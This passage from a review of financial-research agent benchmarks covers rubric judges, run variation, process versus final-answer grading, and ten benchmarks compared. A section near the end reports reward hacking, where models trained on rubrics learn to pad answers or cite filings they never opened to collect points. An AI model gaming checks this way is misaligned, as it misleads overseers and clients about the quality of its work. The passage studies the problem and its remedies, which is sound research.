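Those figures may not carry over to rubric marking, where the judge is often given the correct value. Having that value should at least reduce one problem described in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which a judge accepts a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also finds shared errors in rubric marking, even between two different kinds of judge.

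Another way to test a judge is to plant errors. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, altered correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent to make 300 faulty ones, each with one change, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The test set also included 100 correct runs. For four categories of fault that left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the category. It flagged the correct originals just as often, so those rates don't show that it detected the faults.

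When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step of the trace, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It still missed most of the false promises Mohammadi had added to the replies. A smaller model flagged 99% of all the faults but also every correct run, so its catch rate alone was meaningless. The models were small and the tasks were unrelated to finance, but the method would transfer easily. A tester could take Ruiz's answer about Harrow Tools, replace the fiscal-year figures with calendar-year ones, and see whether the judge rejects only the altered copy.

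### A broken question and a hard one

Galeone and colleagues found possible rubric errors while studying the agent that comes with Vals AI's Finance Agent v2 benchmark. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the benchmark's 27 public questions, the researchers used 18 for development and kept nine for a final test.

One test question, about the casino company Caesars, has eight criteria, and the agent failed all of them in every run. In the three runs with its original settings, it chose three different starting figures, which were 0.6% to 2.1% away from the reference value, while the judge allowed only 0.5%. Galeone and colleagues could not reproduce the rubric from any figure the agent had retrieved. The rubric may be wrong, or the right figure may be in a document the agent never opened.

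Another question was valid, although a language model that diagnosed the failures classed it as faulty, and for a while the researchers did too. It asks about ASP Isotopes' gross margin between February 28, 2024 and February 28, 2025, but the company reports by calendar year. The dates match the reporting period of Renergen, a South African company that ASP Isotopes had agreed to buy. ASP Isotopes had filed Renergen's accounts with an 8-K, and they match nearly all of the rubric. In one run, the agent's search returned those accounts, but the agent used ASP Isotopes' own quarterly figures instead.

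When every run fails a question, an expert should review the question before anyone removes it. A rubric error that affects all models equally barely changes the ranking, but it lowers every score. If the Caesars rubric is wrong, an agent could properly earn at most 82 of the 90 criteria on the nine test questions.

### Seven runs of the same agent

Galeone and colleagues ran the agent seven times on the 18 development questions without changing its settings:

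| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, of 149 | 119 | 116 | 120 | 123 | 105 | 116 | 109 |

The best and worst runs are 12 percentage points apart, and both are among the six that used the same search index. The first run used a different one. The total changed by three between the first two runs, but 19 individual criteria switched between met and missed, so the total doesn't show all of the variation. The judge voted three times on each criterion and its votes rarely differed, so most of the variation probably came from the agent.

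Some failures were fairly consistent, such as the wrong-period filing for Amazon, which occurred in six of the seven runs. With only a single run, there would have been a one-in-seven chance of missing that problem.

Coding agents show the same kind of variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, software and settings, running each ten times on 500 coding tasks. The best and worst runs of each combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The last figure matters most to a client who will ask a question once and rely on the answer.

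Run-to-run variation matters less in a large benchmark because much of it averages out. BigFinanceBench runs each model three times on 928 questions. On a typical question, the standard deviation between runs was 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 10.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wang and colleagues estimate that this variation adds a standard error of less than 0.25 points to any model's overall score. The choice of judge affected GPT-5.5's score far more than run-to-run variation did.

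### A 14-point gain that mostly disappeared

A baseline that scores low by chance can make a change look better than it is. Galeone and colleagues used software that reads the agent's traces, changes its instructions or other settings, and reruns the development questions. With accuracy as the goal, the score rose from 109 to 116 and then to 130 criteria, a gain of 14 percentage points.

The starting score of 109 was the second lowest of the seven unchanged runs, which averaged about 115. The gain over that average was closer to 10 points. The first improvement, of seven criteria, was no larger than the difference between the last two unchanged runs. The next two versions kept the instructions that had scored 130 and added others, but met only 113 and 117 criteria, so the score of 130 may also have been partly luck.

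On the nine test questions, with three runs each, the revised agent met 175 of 270 criteria and the original met 171, a gain of 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −5.3 to +7.2). The new instructions covered ambiguities from the development questions, such as whether "interest" means gross or net interest, and may have helped little on other questions.

A second experiment tried to cut the agent's costs, mainly by using a cheaper model to read documents. Costs on the nine test questions fell to 34% of the original, with an interval from 22% to 58%, so even this small test confirmed a large saving. The change in accuracy was within the noise, and nine questions are too few to confirm a small gain.

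### Naming a fault and finding it

The same study tested whether a language model can explain why a run failed. An analyzer running on Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed 20 failed runs. A panel of four other language models, with no financial analysts, then read the traces without seeing its diagnoses.

| | Analyzer and a reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the same fault | 75 of 80 (94%) | 112 of 120 (93%) |
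| Placed it within five trace events | 45 of 80 (56%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |

The readers' agreement on faults is impressive, but it was easier to reach because they could see which criteria each run had failed. They also came from model families that may miss the same faults, and another language model decided whether two descriptions matched.

Locating a mistake is harder partly because it can span several steps. Suppose an agent opens Harrow's 10-K for the wrong year, copies the revenue from it ten steps later and then calculates a margin. One reader might blame the choice of filing and another the copying, although both have found the same mistake. A developer can use such a diagnosis to decide what to look for, but should read the surrounding trace before changing anything.

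The analyzer also made claims that the evidence contradicted. In one Caesars run, it wrote that correcting a single choice would fix every later figure. In another run, the agent made that choice correctly and still failed all eight criteria. Someone with only the first trace would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

The readers and the analyzer also disagreed about responsibility for the failures. Under the researchers' rules, 13 of the 20 failures needed better instructions, four needed a better model and three needed better tools. The readers blamed the model in 66 of their 80 labels. Galeone and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the readers judging who made the mistake, while the rules are based on who could fix it. Such counts therefore depend heavily on how responsibility is defined.

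The study covers one agent, nine test questions and 20 failed runs, so its percentages may not apply to other agents. Its authors work for Alomana, which sells agent software, and they used the company's own tool for the diagnoses and the changes. But they set the rules for judging success before looking at the test results, and they reported that the accuracy gain did not meet them.

### What a score should come with

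A trustworthy report needs repeated runs, intervals that reflect the choice of questions, more than one judge, and spot checks by experts. None of these three evaluations reports all four:

| | BigFinanceBench | *FinFIRST* | Galeone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per question | 3 | 1 | 7 in development, 3 in the test |
| Interval over questions | Yes | No | Yes, for the test |
| Judges | 2 | 1 | 1, voting three times |
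| Published agreement with experts | No | Yes, on 50 responses | No |

An interval over questions shows how much a score might change with a different set of similar questions. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws a new set at random from the existing questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score thousands of times. For an average over Q questions with R runs each, the uncertainty has two parts:

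variance of the score = (variance between questions ÷ Q) + (variance between runs ÷ (Q × R))

More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. BigFinanceBench's intervals of up to ±2.3 points imply that a model's scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of as much as 36 points, far more than the typical variation between runs. A benchmark of 123 questions with a similar spread would have a margin of about ±6 points, and running each question ten times would barely narrow it.

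Repeated runs are more useful when a developer compares two versions of an agent on the same questions. Much of the variation between questions then cancels out, but random variation between runs remains and can be as large as the improvement.

Expert time is expensive, so experts could spend some of it on items where the judges disagree. In Luan and colleagues' sample, the three judges split on 616 items, and the analysts also split on 371 of those. But experts should check a random sample of unanimous marks too. Of the 3,436 items on which the judges were unanimous, the analysts split on 569 and unanimously gave the opposite mark on another 38.

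## What process grading shows that final answers do not

A rubric takes far longer to write than a reference answer, and judges disagree more about how to apply it. Process grading is therefore worth using only if it reveals something that final answers don't.

### Reasons to mark only the answer

A BigFinanceBench rubric takes more work to write than an answer key, which needs only one value per question. The rubric also needs a median of 13 criteria with weights and tolerances, and a second expert has to check them all. Grading only final answers would save time that the designers could use to write more questions, which would narrow the benchmark's margin of error more than extra runs would.

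Final answers are also easier to grade consistently. BigFinanceBench's two judges nearly always agree on final answers, but their rubric scores for GPT-5.5 differ by 5.3 points.

With an answer key, all valid methods also get the same credit. The analyst who took the short route through the Udemy question would get full marks for answering 1.74%, but could lose 14 of the 32 points under the rubric. This will matter more if agents find good methods that the experts didn't think of. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of chip design, where a developer can reward low power use and a small area without knowing how to lay out a chip, but would need that knowledge to mark each step.

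### Reasons to mark the steps

Process grading can catch lucky answers. Bell used the wrong year and the wrong definition of profit for Harrow Tools and still reported the correct 12.0%. Even if such luck is rare, it evens out over hundreds of questions only if all models are equally lucky. Grading only final answers will overrate a model that takes more shortcuts than another, however many questions there are.

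Grading each step also helps developers find where an agent went wrong. An agent that opened the wrong filing needs a different fix from one that made a division error, but both score zero if only the final answer is graded. Developers can also find these errors by reading failed runs, but that is slow when there are thousands of them.

Analysts review each other's work step by step, without an answer key. A benchmark has a key, but a client using the agent won't, and will need a derivation to check. If the benchmark grades only final answers, the client can't learn from its scores whether the agent usually supplies a good derivation.

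Benchmark designers have partly addressed the complaint about unusual methods. FinFIRST's experts list alternative evidence and equivalent definitions, and BigFinanceBench told its writers to include only steps that 95 of 100 experts would require. The Udemy rubric shows that such precautions don't always work.

### Ten models ranked twice

Wang and colleagues scored the same runs both ways:

| Model | Rubric score | Final-answer accuracy | Gap in points |
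|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 41.5% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 44.3% | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 38.4% | 20.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.9% | 35.7% | 19.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.3% | 30.0% | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2% | 26.6% | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 26.2% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 34.9% | 5.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.7% | 20.8% | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.3% | 6.6% | 15.7 |

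The two scores correlate at 0.94 across the ten models and rank 41 of the 45 pairs in the same order. Anyone who only wants a rough ranking could do without the rubrics.

The two scores agree partly because the final answer earns a large share of the rubric points (10 of 32 for Udemy). The correlation also depends heavily on GPT-5.4 Mini, which is far behind on both scores. Without that model, it falls to about 0.88. A correlation between averages is also weak evidence that a particular correct answer was soundly derived.

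Four pairs of models rank in a different order on final answers than on the rubric. Three of these pairs involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, which outranks Qwen 3.6 27B, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on final answers but not on the rubric. The fourth pair is GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which nearly tie on the rubric.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 8.7 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on final answers and 2.3 points lower on the rubric. The rubric gap is about the size of the margin of error, so the safer reading is that Pro is clearly better at reaching the answer and no better at showing its work. Pro may have done more of its work in private reasoning, which the judges could not see, or used methods that the rubrics don't cover. Flash often ran out of steps before submitting an answer, so it missed the final answer but kept the rubric points it had already earned.

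The rubric is more informative than final-answer grading about individual questions. It gives intermediate scores to a large number of partly solved questions, many of which final-answer grading scores as low as complete failures.

Some findings that seem to support using rubrics would also have emerged from grading final answers alone. The top three models have different strengths, and each earns the best rubric score on roughly a third of the questions. Wang and colleagues estimate that choosing a model according to the type of work and the type of source would raise the best rubric score by 4.5 points and the best final-answer accuracy by 4.7 points, so either measure would have shown the benefit.

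### One correct answer in six

*FinFIRST* measures how often an individual answer is correct but lacks complete evidence. It splits each question's criteria into an answer layer, which covers the calculation and the final answer, and an evidence layer, which covers everything else. If a question only requires looking up a figure, the criteria for finding that figure become the answer layer. A response is correct if it meets all the criteria in the answer layer, and fully supported if it also meets all those in the evidence layer.

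unsupported-correct rate = correct answers with incomplete evidence ÷ all correct answers

Five of the 123 questions can't be split this way. The 15 models made 1,770 attempts at the others:

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 949 |
| Correct with incomplete evidence | 201 |
| Wrong, with some research credited | 467 |
| Wrong, with nothing credited | 153 |

The rate is therefore 201 ÷ 1,150, or 17.48%. Grading against an answer key would also give zero to all 620 wrong attempts, although three-quarters of them included some research that deserved credit.

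The rate varies enough between models to change their order:

| Model | Correct answers, of 118 | Fully supported | Unsupported-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 84 | 8.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91 | 82 | 9.89% |
| Kimi K3 | 89 | 70 | 21.35% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 84 | 73 | 13.10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78 | 51 | 34.62% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77 | 68 | 11.69% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash gave one more correct answer than GLM-5.3-Flash but 17 fewer fully supported answers. It ranks eighth of the 15 models on correct answers and ties for twelfth on fully supported ones. This is good evidence that unsupported answers are not spread evenly across models.

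An agent can reach an unsupported answer through sound work rather than luck. In the Meta advertising example, Agent B did all the work correctly but didn't name its sources, so its answer would count as unsupported. Gemini's low score for sources suggests that many of its unsupported answers are like this. A client would still have to find the documents again, but that is a smaller problem than discovering that the answer uses data from the wrong year.

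Marking errors also raise the rate, because one wrongly failed criterion can make a sound answer look unsupported. If the judge wrongly failed 3% of the evidence criteria that responses had met, about 9% of fully supported answers with three such criteria would be counted as unsupported. That is roughly GPT-5.6 Sol's whole rate, so the lowest rates in the table might be mostly marking error, though Gemini's rate is too high to be.

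Some faults leave no gap in the response. Bo and colleagues found violations in 50.8% of passing runs by reading the executed programs. The judge receives only what the agent submits, so it would probably miss many violations like these.

### Is calculation the weak point?

Results from FinFIRST and BigFinanceBench seem to conflict on where agents fail. In FinFIRST, all 15 models score lower on calculation and answer formation than on finding figures, by between 5.27 points (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 21.80 points (DeepSeek-V4-Flash). FinFIRST calls this a common bottleneck. But in BigFinanceBench, nine models earn between 84.1% and 87.6% of the Calculation points when they have full marks for Retrieval and Definition.

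The explanation is that the scores cover different runs. *FinFIRST*'s calculation score is unconditional, which means that it includes runs in which the agent started with wrong figures. BigFinanceBench's 84.1% to 87.6% is conditional on what Wang and colleagues call a clean setup, with every Retrieval and Definition criterion met. If every run has the same number of points available, the two are related as follows:

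unconditional score = (share of clean runs × score in clean runs) + (share of other runs × score in other runs)

Suppose two agents both earn 86% of the calculation points after a clean setup and 20% otherwise. The first has a clean setup in 80% of its runs and the second in 50%. Their unconditional scores are 72.8% and 53.0%, although they calculate equally well.

An agent with perfect arithmetic would still show the pattern in *FinFIRST*, scoring lower on calculation than on finding figures. If a question needs two figures and the agent finds each 90% of the time, independently of the other, it earns 90% of the points for finding figures. It has both figures in only 81% of runs, so it earns 81% of the points for the calculation. The benchmark's calculation category also includes whether the answer is complete and in the required format, so a low score could have little to do with arithmetic.

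A client can learn from the unconditional score how often the calculated result will be right. A developer deciding what to improve would learn more from the conditional score, and *FinFIRST* already has the marks needed to compute it.

### Comparing models on the same question

Clean runs are a selected group. The nine models made about 25,000 runs in total, and only 2,909 are in the comparison. The others either had a Retrieval or Definition mistake or came from questions without criteria in all three categories. The table shows six of the models:

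| Model | Clean runs | Calculation score | Difference from average on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 444 | 86.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 440 | 87.6% | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 368 | 86.3% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 282 | 85.3% | −0.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 186 | 84.1% | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 181 | 84.1% | −2.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has more than twice as many clean runs as Gemma 4 31B, but its calculation score is only 2.3 points higher. Most of the difference between them arises before the calculation.

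The raw scores could mislead if weaker models have clean runs mainly on easy questions. Suppose model A has clean runs on an easy question, where it scores 95%, and a hard one, where it scores 65%. Model B has a clean run only on the easy question and scores 93%. B's average is 13 points higher, even though A did better on the question they share.

The last column corrects for this with question fixed effects, the same-question comparison described earlier. This method compares two models only on questions where both had clean runs, or indirectly through a chain of other models that share such questions. The adjusted scores span 5.1 points, compared with 3.6 for the raw scores, so the mix of questions had slightly narrowed the gap between the models.

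Fixed effects correct for which questions are in the comparison, but not for which runs. If a weak model has a clean setup on a hard question in only one of three runs, that may be the run in which it understood the question best. Its calculation score might be lower if it were given the right figures in all three. Wang and colleagues call the analysis descriptive and don't claim it isolates a cause. The result also doesn't hold for all ten models, because GPT-5.4 Mini, which they left out, scored unusually low in its few clean runs.

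A better test would give every model the correct figures and definitions and grade only the rest of the work. Even after a clean setup, these models still lose 12% to 16% of the Calculation points. Some of that loss may come from choosing the wrong formula, which BigFinanceBench often labels as Calculation.

### From marking to training

Developers can also use grades as rewards in training to make a model more likely to produce work that scores well. Early research on this used mathematics problems, where people could check each step.

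Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model on grade-school word problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another imitated complete human solutions. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% of the first version's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One solution correctly calculated that 6 face masks a day makes 12 in two days, but its reasoning included the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

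Outcome training needed much less human work because people supplied only a number for each problem instead of a full solution. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome training suits tasks with a reliable and complete test of success, and that process feedback suits most others. They mention question answering as a case where a correct answer is hard to rely on without its sources. The same is true of most financial research.

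Their best system cut the share of correct answers with a wrong step to 3.4%. It used a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) trained only on final answers. The reward model's scores nevertheless matched human marks for individual steps 85% of the time, more often than they matched the labels it was trained on (77%). This may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer. In finance, a wrong step probably has more chances to go unnoticed, as Bell's did.

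Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared process-trained and outcome-trained reward models on harder problems. OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Step labels and outcome labels carry the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also show where the first mistake is in a wrong one. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of many attempts at a problem. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process-trained model's picks were right 72.9% of the time and the outcome-trained model's 63.8%.

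The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so that comparison wasn't quite fair. In a smaller experiment with identical solutions, training on process labels again worked best. Training on labels based on the final answer worked worst, partly because those labels marked solutions as correct when faulty reasoning led to the right answer. Lightman and colleagues did not go on to train the model that wrote the solutions.

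Human labels on this scale are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several ways to avoid them. In one, a model completes a solution many times from a given step, and the step's rating is the share of completions that reach the right answer. In finance, this method could give a high rating to Bell's choice of accounts, because it leads to 12.0%. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. There is no obvious equivalent for accounting judgments, so a developer in finance would more likely use a rubric.

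### Rewarding evidence

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents with a rubric made from the facts contained in each question. An agent gets credit for a fact only if it names the people or things involved, its cited pages support the fact, and other supported facts link it to the final answer. The reward combines this rubric score with the result:

reward = 0.7 × answer + 0.3 × answer × rubric score

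The answer term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the rubric score is relative to the best attempt at the same question. A right answer with no evidence therefore scores 0.7, and a wrong answer scores 0 however well the agent documents it.

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the larger of the two models scored 20.5% before this training. Rewarding only correct answers lowered its score to 18.9%, while the combined reward raised it to 24.8%. In these tests, the agent could work with twice as much text as in training. With the training limit, the combined reward had a smaller lead (17.9% to 16.0%). Similar gains on three other benchmarks suggest that rewarding evidence can also improve final answers.

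### Learning the checklist

A model trained against a rubric can also learn to satisfy the criteria without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models on medical and science questions and had three stronger judges recheck the marks. When a weak judge graded the answers during training, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the newly earned medical marks at the start and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

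The weak judge made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. It gave credit when a response met only part of a multi-part requirement, when the response only implied the required point, or when a statement was on topic but not specific enough. BigFinanceBench's rules for atomic and precise criteria should prevent many of these mistakes.

A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. When the three strong judges used the rubric, they preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the better judge over the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalized errors or padding.

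*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the mismatch between rubric scores and answer quality to adding up points. When each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, a model can make up for missing the important decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. In the paper's medical experiment, training raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

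Shorter answers didn't solve the problem. Grouping the same criteria, and giving a group points only if the response met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version of the method also gave each group a condition that cancelled its points, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the rubric score to 35.0 and the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Strict pass and gates apply a similar rule to a whole question, so they may be safer rewards than a sum of points, although they give a model less to learn from when it fails.

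Other remedies change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains on a random subset of the criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the model to learn one fixed checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects and repairs them before training starts.

None of these experiments involved financial rubrics, which should be harder to exploit because they require exact figures. But BigFinanceBench's weights run from 1 to 10, with no deductions, so an agent could add doubtful figures with little risk to its score. Criteria for sources are probably the easiest to exploit. If the judge sees only the final response, an agent could learn to name the 10-K without opening it, and its unsupported-correct rate would fall even though its research had not improved. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by checking each fact against text the agent retrieved.

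A developer who trains on a rubric also needs a separate test, because the training score may stay high even as the model gets worse. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training score was at or near its peak when training ended, but the model's score on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, had peaked less than halfway through and then lost a quarter of its gain.

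## What current benchmarks measure and leave out

The table compares ten benchmarks, whose tasks range from short questions about filings to the analysis of whole deals. Among those for longer work, *FINDEEPRESEARCH* (Zhu, Ng and colleagues, 2025) grades reports on listed companies, and *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) grades assignments from private equity and investment banking. Two unrelated benchmarks share the name *FrontierFinance*, so the table adds the company behind each. One, from Samaya, a company with its own research agent, grades investment research (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026). The other, by Krumdick and colleagues, most of them at Kensho and S&P Global, grades spreadsheet models.

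| Benchmark | Task | Evidence graded | Marks for source, period, definition and calculation | Main score | Latest best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2.1 | Questions about company filings | Final answer | Checks on facts and figures, without separate marks by stage | Partial credit, with gates | 69.47%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 19, 2026 |
| BigFinanceBench | Research questions with short answers | Answer and trace | Retrieval 29.5%, definition 5.8%, calculation 63.2%; source seldom marked | Share of points | 67.1%, August 3, 2026 |
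| *FinFIRST* | Financial search | Final response | Source 17.0%, figures 59.5%, calculation and answer 23.5% | Share of points | 87.61%, Claude Opus 5, September 2026 |
| BuySideFlow | Research in a Chinese database | Output, plus an audit of some programs | Dates and record versions, in the audit only | Right or wrong | 36.8%, GPT-5.5 in Codex, November 2026 |
| FrontierFinance (Samaya) | Open-ended questions from investors | Final report | 74% of criteria test factual data; each has a source label | Share of criteria met | 56.0%, Samaya's agent, August 2026 |
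| FrontierFinance (Kensho) | Spreadsheet models | Finished files | Gate on source and period; graduated marks for figures and formulas | Share of points | 70.9%, GPT-5.4, April 2026 |
| FinDeepResearch | Company reports in a set format | Report | Facts, calculation, summary and interpretation; none for source | Share of marks | 37.9%, OpenAI's o3 deep research, October 2025 |
| ICBCBench | Short questions and reports | Answer, or report and cited pages | Citations and source quality, 10% each of the report score | Average of both parts | 58.67% in English and 63.38% in Chinese, both with GPT-5.5, June 2026 |
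| Deep FinResearch Bench | Reports on large US companies | Report and cited pages | Separate measures for citations, assumptions and forecasts | No single score | 86.0% of claims supported, OpenAI's agent, April 2026 |
| DeepFinance | Deal assignments | Finished work and trace | Output, workflow and judgment | Share of criteria met | 57.6%, GPT-6 Astra, November 5, 2026 |

The grading rules in the first row are from Finance Agent v2. The BigFinanceBench figure comes from AllMind's guide and is more recent than the 58.8% that Wang and colleagues reported in June for older models. Only Finance Agent and DeepFinance have results for models as new as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. FinDeepResearch's best score is more than a year old and probably far below what current agents would achieve.

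Few of these benchmarks base part of the score on sources, and only BuySideFlow systematically checks which dates an agent relied on. None of the ten benchmarks gives separate scores for all five choices that a second analyst must check: source, period, definition, assumptions and calculation.

### Complete reports with wrong contents

Zhu and colleagues give the agent a template with six sections and 18 subsections, from the income statement to the share price. They chose eight companies from each of eight markets: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Hong Kong, Australia, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. Each report has 247 graded items, which makes 15,808 in total.

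Items that require finding or calculating a figure are worth one mark, and those that require a summary or an interpretation are worth two, for a maximum of 350 marks per report. Depending on the item, a language model compares the answer with a reference, counts how many of three to five reference claims the answer covers, or writes a ten-point scale from the reference and applies it. Language models also drafted the reference reports, which more than 30 people with finance training helped check in two rounds. Key figures had to match in two independent sources unless an expert settled the conflict.

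A separate score covers the format. Seven of the 16 systems followed the template perfectly, but the best score for content was only 37.9%. A client who receives a report with every heading and table in place therefore can't assume that the figures are right. The best result for each skill was:

| Skill | Best score |
|---|---|
| Finding facts | 59.5% |
| Summarizing | 44.8% |
| Calculating | 44.6% |
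| Interpreting | 20.3% |

The best score by market ranged from 34.7% for China to 46.7% for Singapore. The market performance section was the hardest, with a best score of 17.0%, partly because it requires a year of adjusted share prices, which the agents struggled to obtain.

Zhu and colleagues want claims to be traceable to their sources, but all three grading methods compare the answer with a reference. A correct figure from an unreliable website therefore earns full marks.

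### Questions that investors leave open

Investors seldom supply a template. Samaya's finance experts wrote 220 questions that keep some of the vagueness of real requests, such as mentioning a period of several quarters without exact dates. Each question comes with the date the investor supposedly asked it. One of the easiest is how many people US Steel employs. For one of the hardest, the agent must find biotechnology companies worth over $10 billion with late-stage trial results in 2025, rank them by how much analysts' price targets differ, and then study trading in the top company's shares. That question has 300 criteria, compared with an average of 52.5.

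The experts labeled each criterion with the type of source they expected. SEC filings account for 39% of the criteria, and earnings calls, market data and news account for many of the others. Some criteria are labeled "professional knowledge", which includes valuation work and the analyst's own synthesis. They make up 32% of the criteria for questions about sectors and the wider economy. Professional-knowledge criteria are the hardest to audit because there may be no single document for a reviewer to check.

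Agents did worst on the most open questions. The best scores were 39% on sectors and the economy and 33% on screening (searching for companies that fit a description). Some of those low marks may be unfair, because two analysts can screen the same market and produce different but equally good lists. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues accept that a valid answer can lose marks if it differs from the expert's. They argue that this evens out over many questions, which is reasonable for comparing agents but doesn't help someone check a single list.

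They also conclude that the harness affects the results more than the model does. Their own figures support this only in part:

| Model | Web search only | Finance Agent v2 harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% |

The better tools more than doubled GPT-5.5's score but did not improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's. With the same tools, the nine models tested scored between 30.5% and 49.2%, so the choice of model also mattered a lot. Samaya's agent scored 56.0%, but it uses the company's own models, tools and data index, so its lead in this comparison can't be attributed to any one of them.

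### Correct calculations from the wrong inputs

DeepFinance tests agents on 21 tasks that would take a professional 27.1 hours on average. Each task comes with a data room, a collection of files that a buyer or lender would examine before a deal. An average data room has 19 files, including spreadsheets, contracts, emails and meeting notes, and some of them conflict. The rubrics average 84 criteria, which cover the finished work, the agent's use of evidence and the judgments behind its assumptions. Graders see the finished work and evidence of how the agent produced it.

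In one task, an investment committee meets that afternoon to discuss buying a company called Corliss. The seller wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million if two products go into production. The agent must decide what price to recommend. The reference solution starts from EBITDA of $7.180 million for 2025 and adjusts it to $7.520 million, a level that it considers sustainable. It then values the company in line with similar ones, at about 8.735 times EBITDA:

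- Value of the business: 7.520 × 8.735 ≈ $65.684 million
- Value to shareholders: 65.684 − 11.290 of net debt − 0.517 for working capital = $53.877 million

The solution includes a division of the price among the shareholders, followed by a recommendation to offer $50.803 million in cash, with completion on April 1, 2026. If an agent skipped the adjustment and used $7.180 million, the value it calculated for shareholders would be about $3.0 million too low, even if all its later calculations were correct.

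Hahn and colleagues found several mistakes of this kind. In a lending task, agents did the arithmetic for how much a company could borrow correctly but used the wrong earnings subtotal. In a task about drug royalties, they correctly applied the payment caps and milestone rules to a forecast that left out a sales channel. These cases fit the BigFinanceBench results, in which most models calculated well once they had the right inputs.

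Agents also failed to act on evidence they had found. In one acquisition, a different closing date would have changed the payouts to shareholders and lowered the necessary offer by $1.25 million. In several attempts, leading models noted that the buyer could choose the date, but none found the saving. Those attempts would have earned credit under an ordinary retrieval criterion, such as "identifies the buyer's right to choose the date". Hahn and colleagues say that agents missed the implications of relevant evidence in most tasks, but give no count.

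GPT-6 Astra led with 57.6%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 49.5% to 66.2%, mainly because there are only 21 tasks. The next three models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored between 54.3% and 54.8%, too close to the leader for the test to distinguish them. The paper reports only total scores, so readers can't tell whether a model lost more marks on its output or on its judgment. It also gives no score for human professionals, which makes 57.6% hard to interpret, since even experts averaged only 77.2% on the rubrics in Kensho's benchmark.

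### Earnings questions and financial models

Claude Fable 5.2 led Finance Agent v2.1 on November 19, 2026 with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. The top nine models scored within three points of one another, but Inkling 2 Small, in sixth place with 67.54%, cost $0.18 per question, compared with $4.83 for Claude Fable 5.2.

The overall scores conceal large differences between types of work. Vals AI published the best result in each category of version 2, as of October 29, 2026:

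| Category | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | 84.8% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| General qualitative questions | 83.4% | Muse Spark 1.3 Max |
| General quantitative questions | 81.8% | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Market analysis | 79.7% | Gemini 4 Argon |
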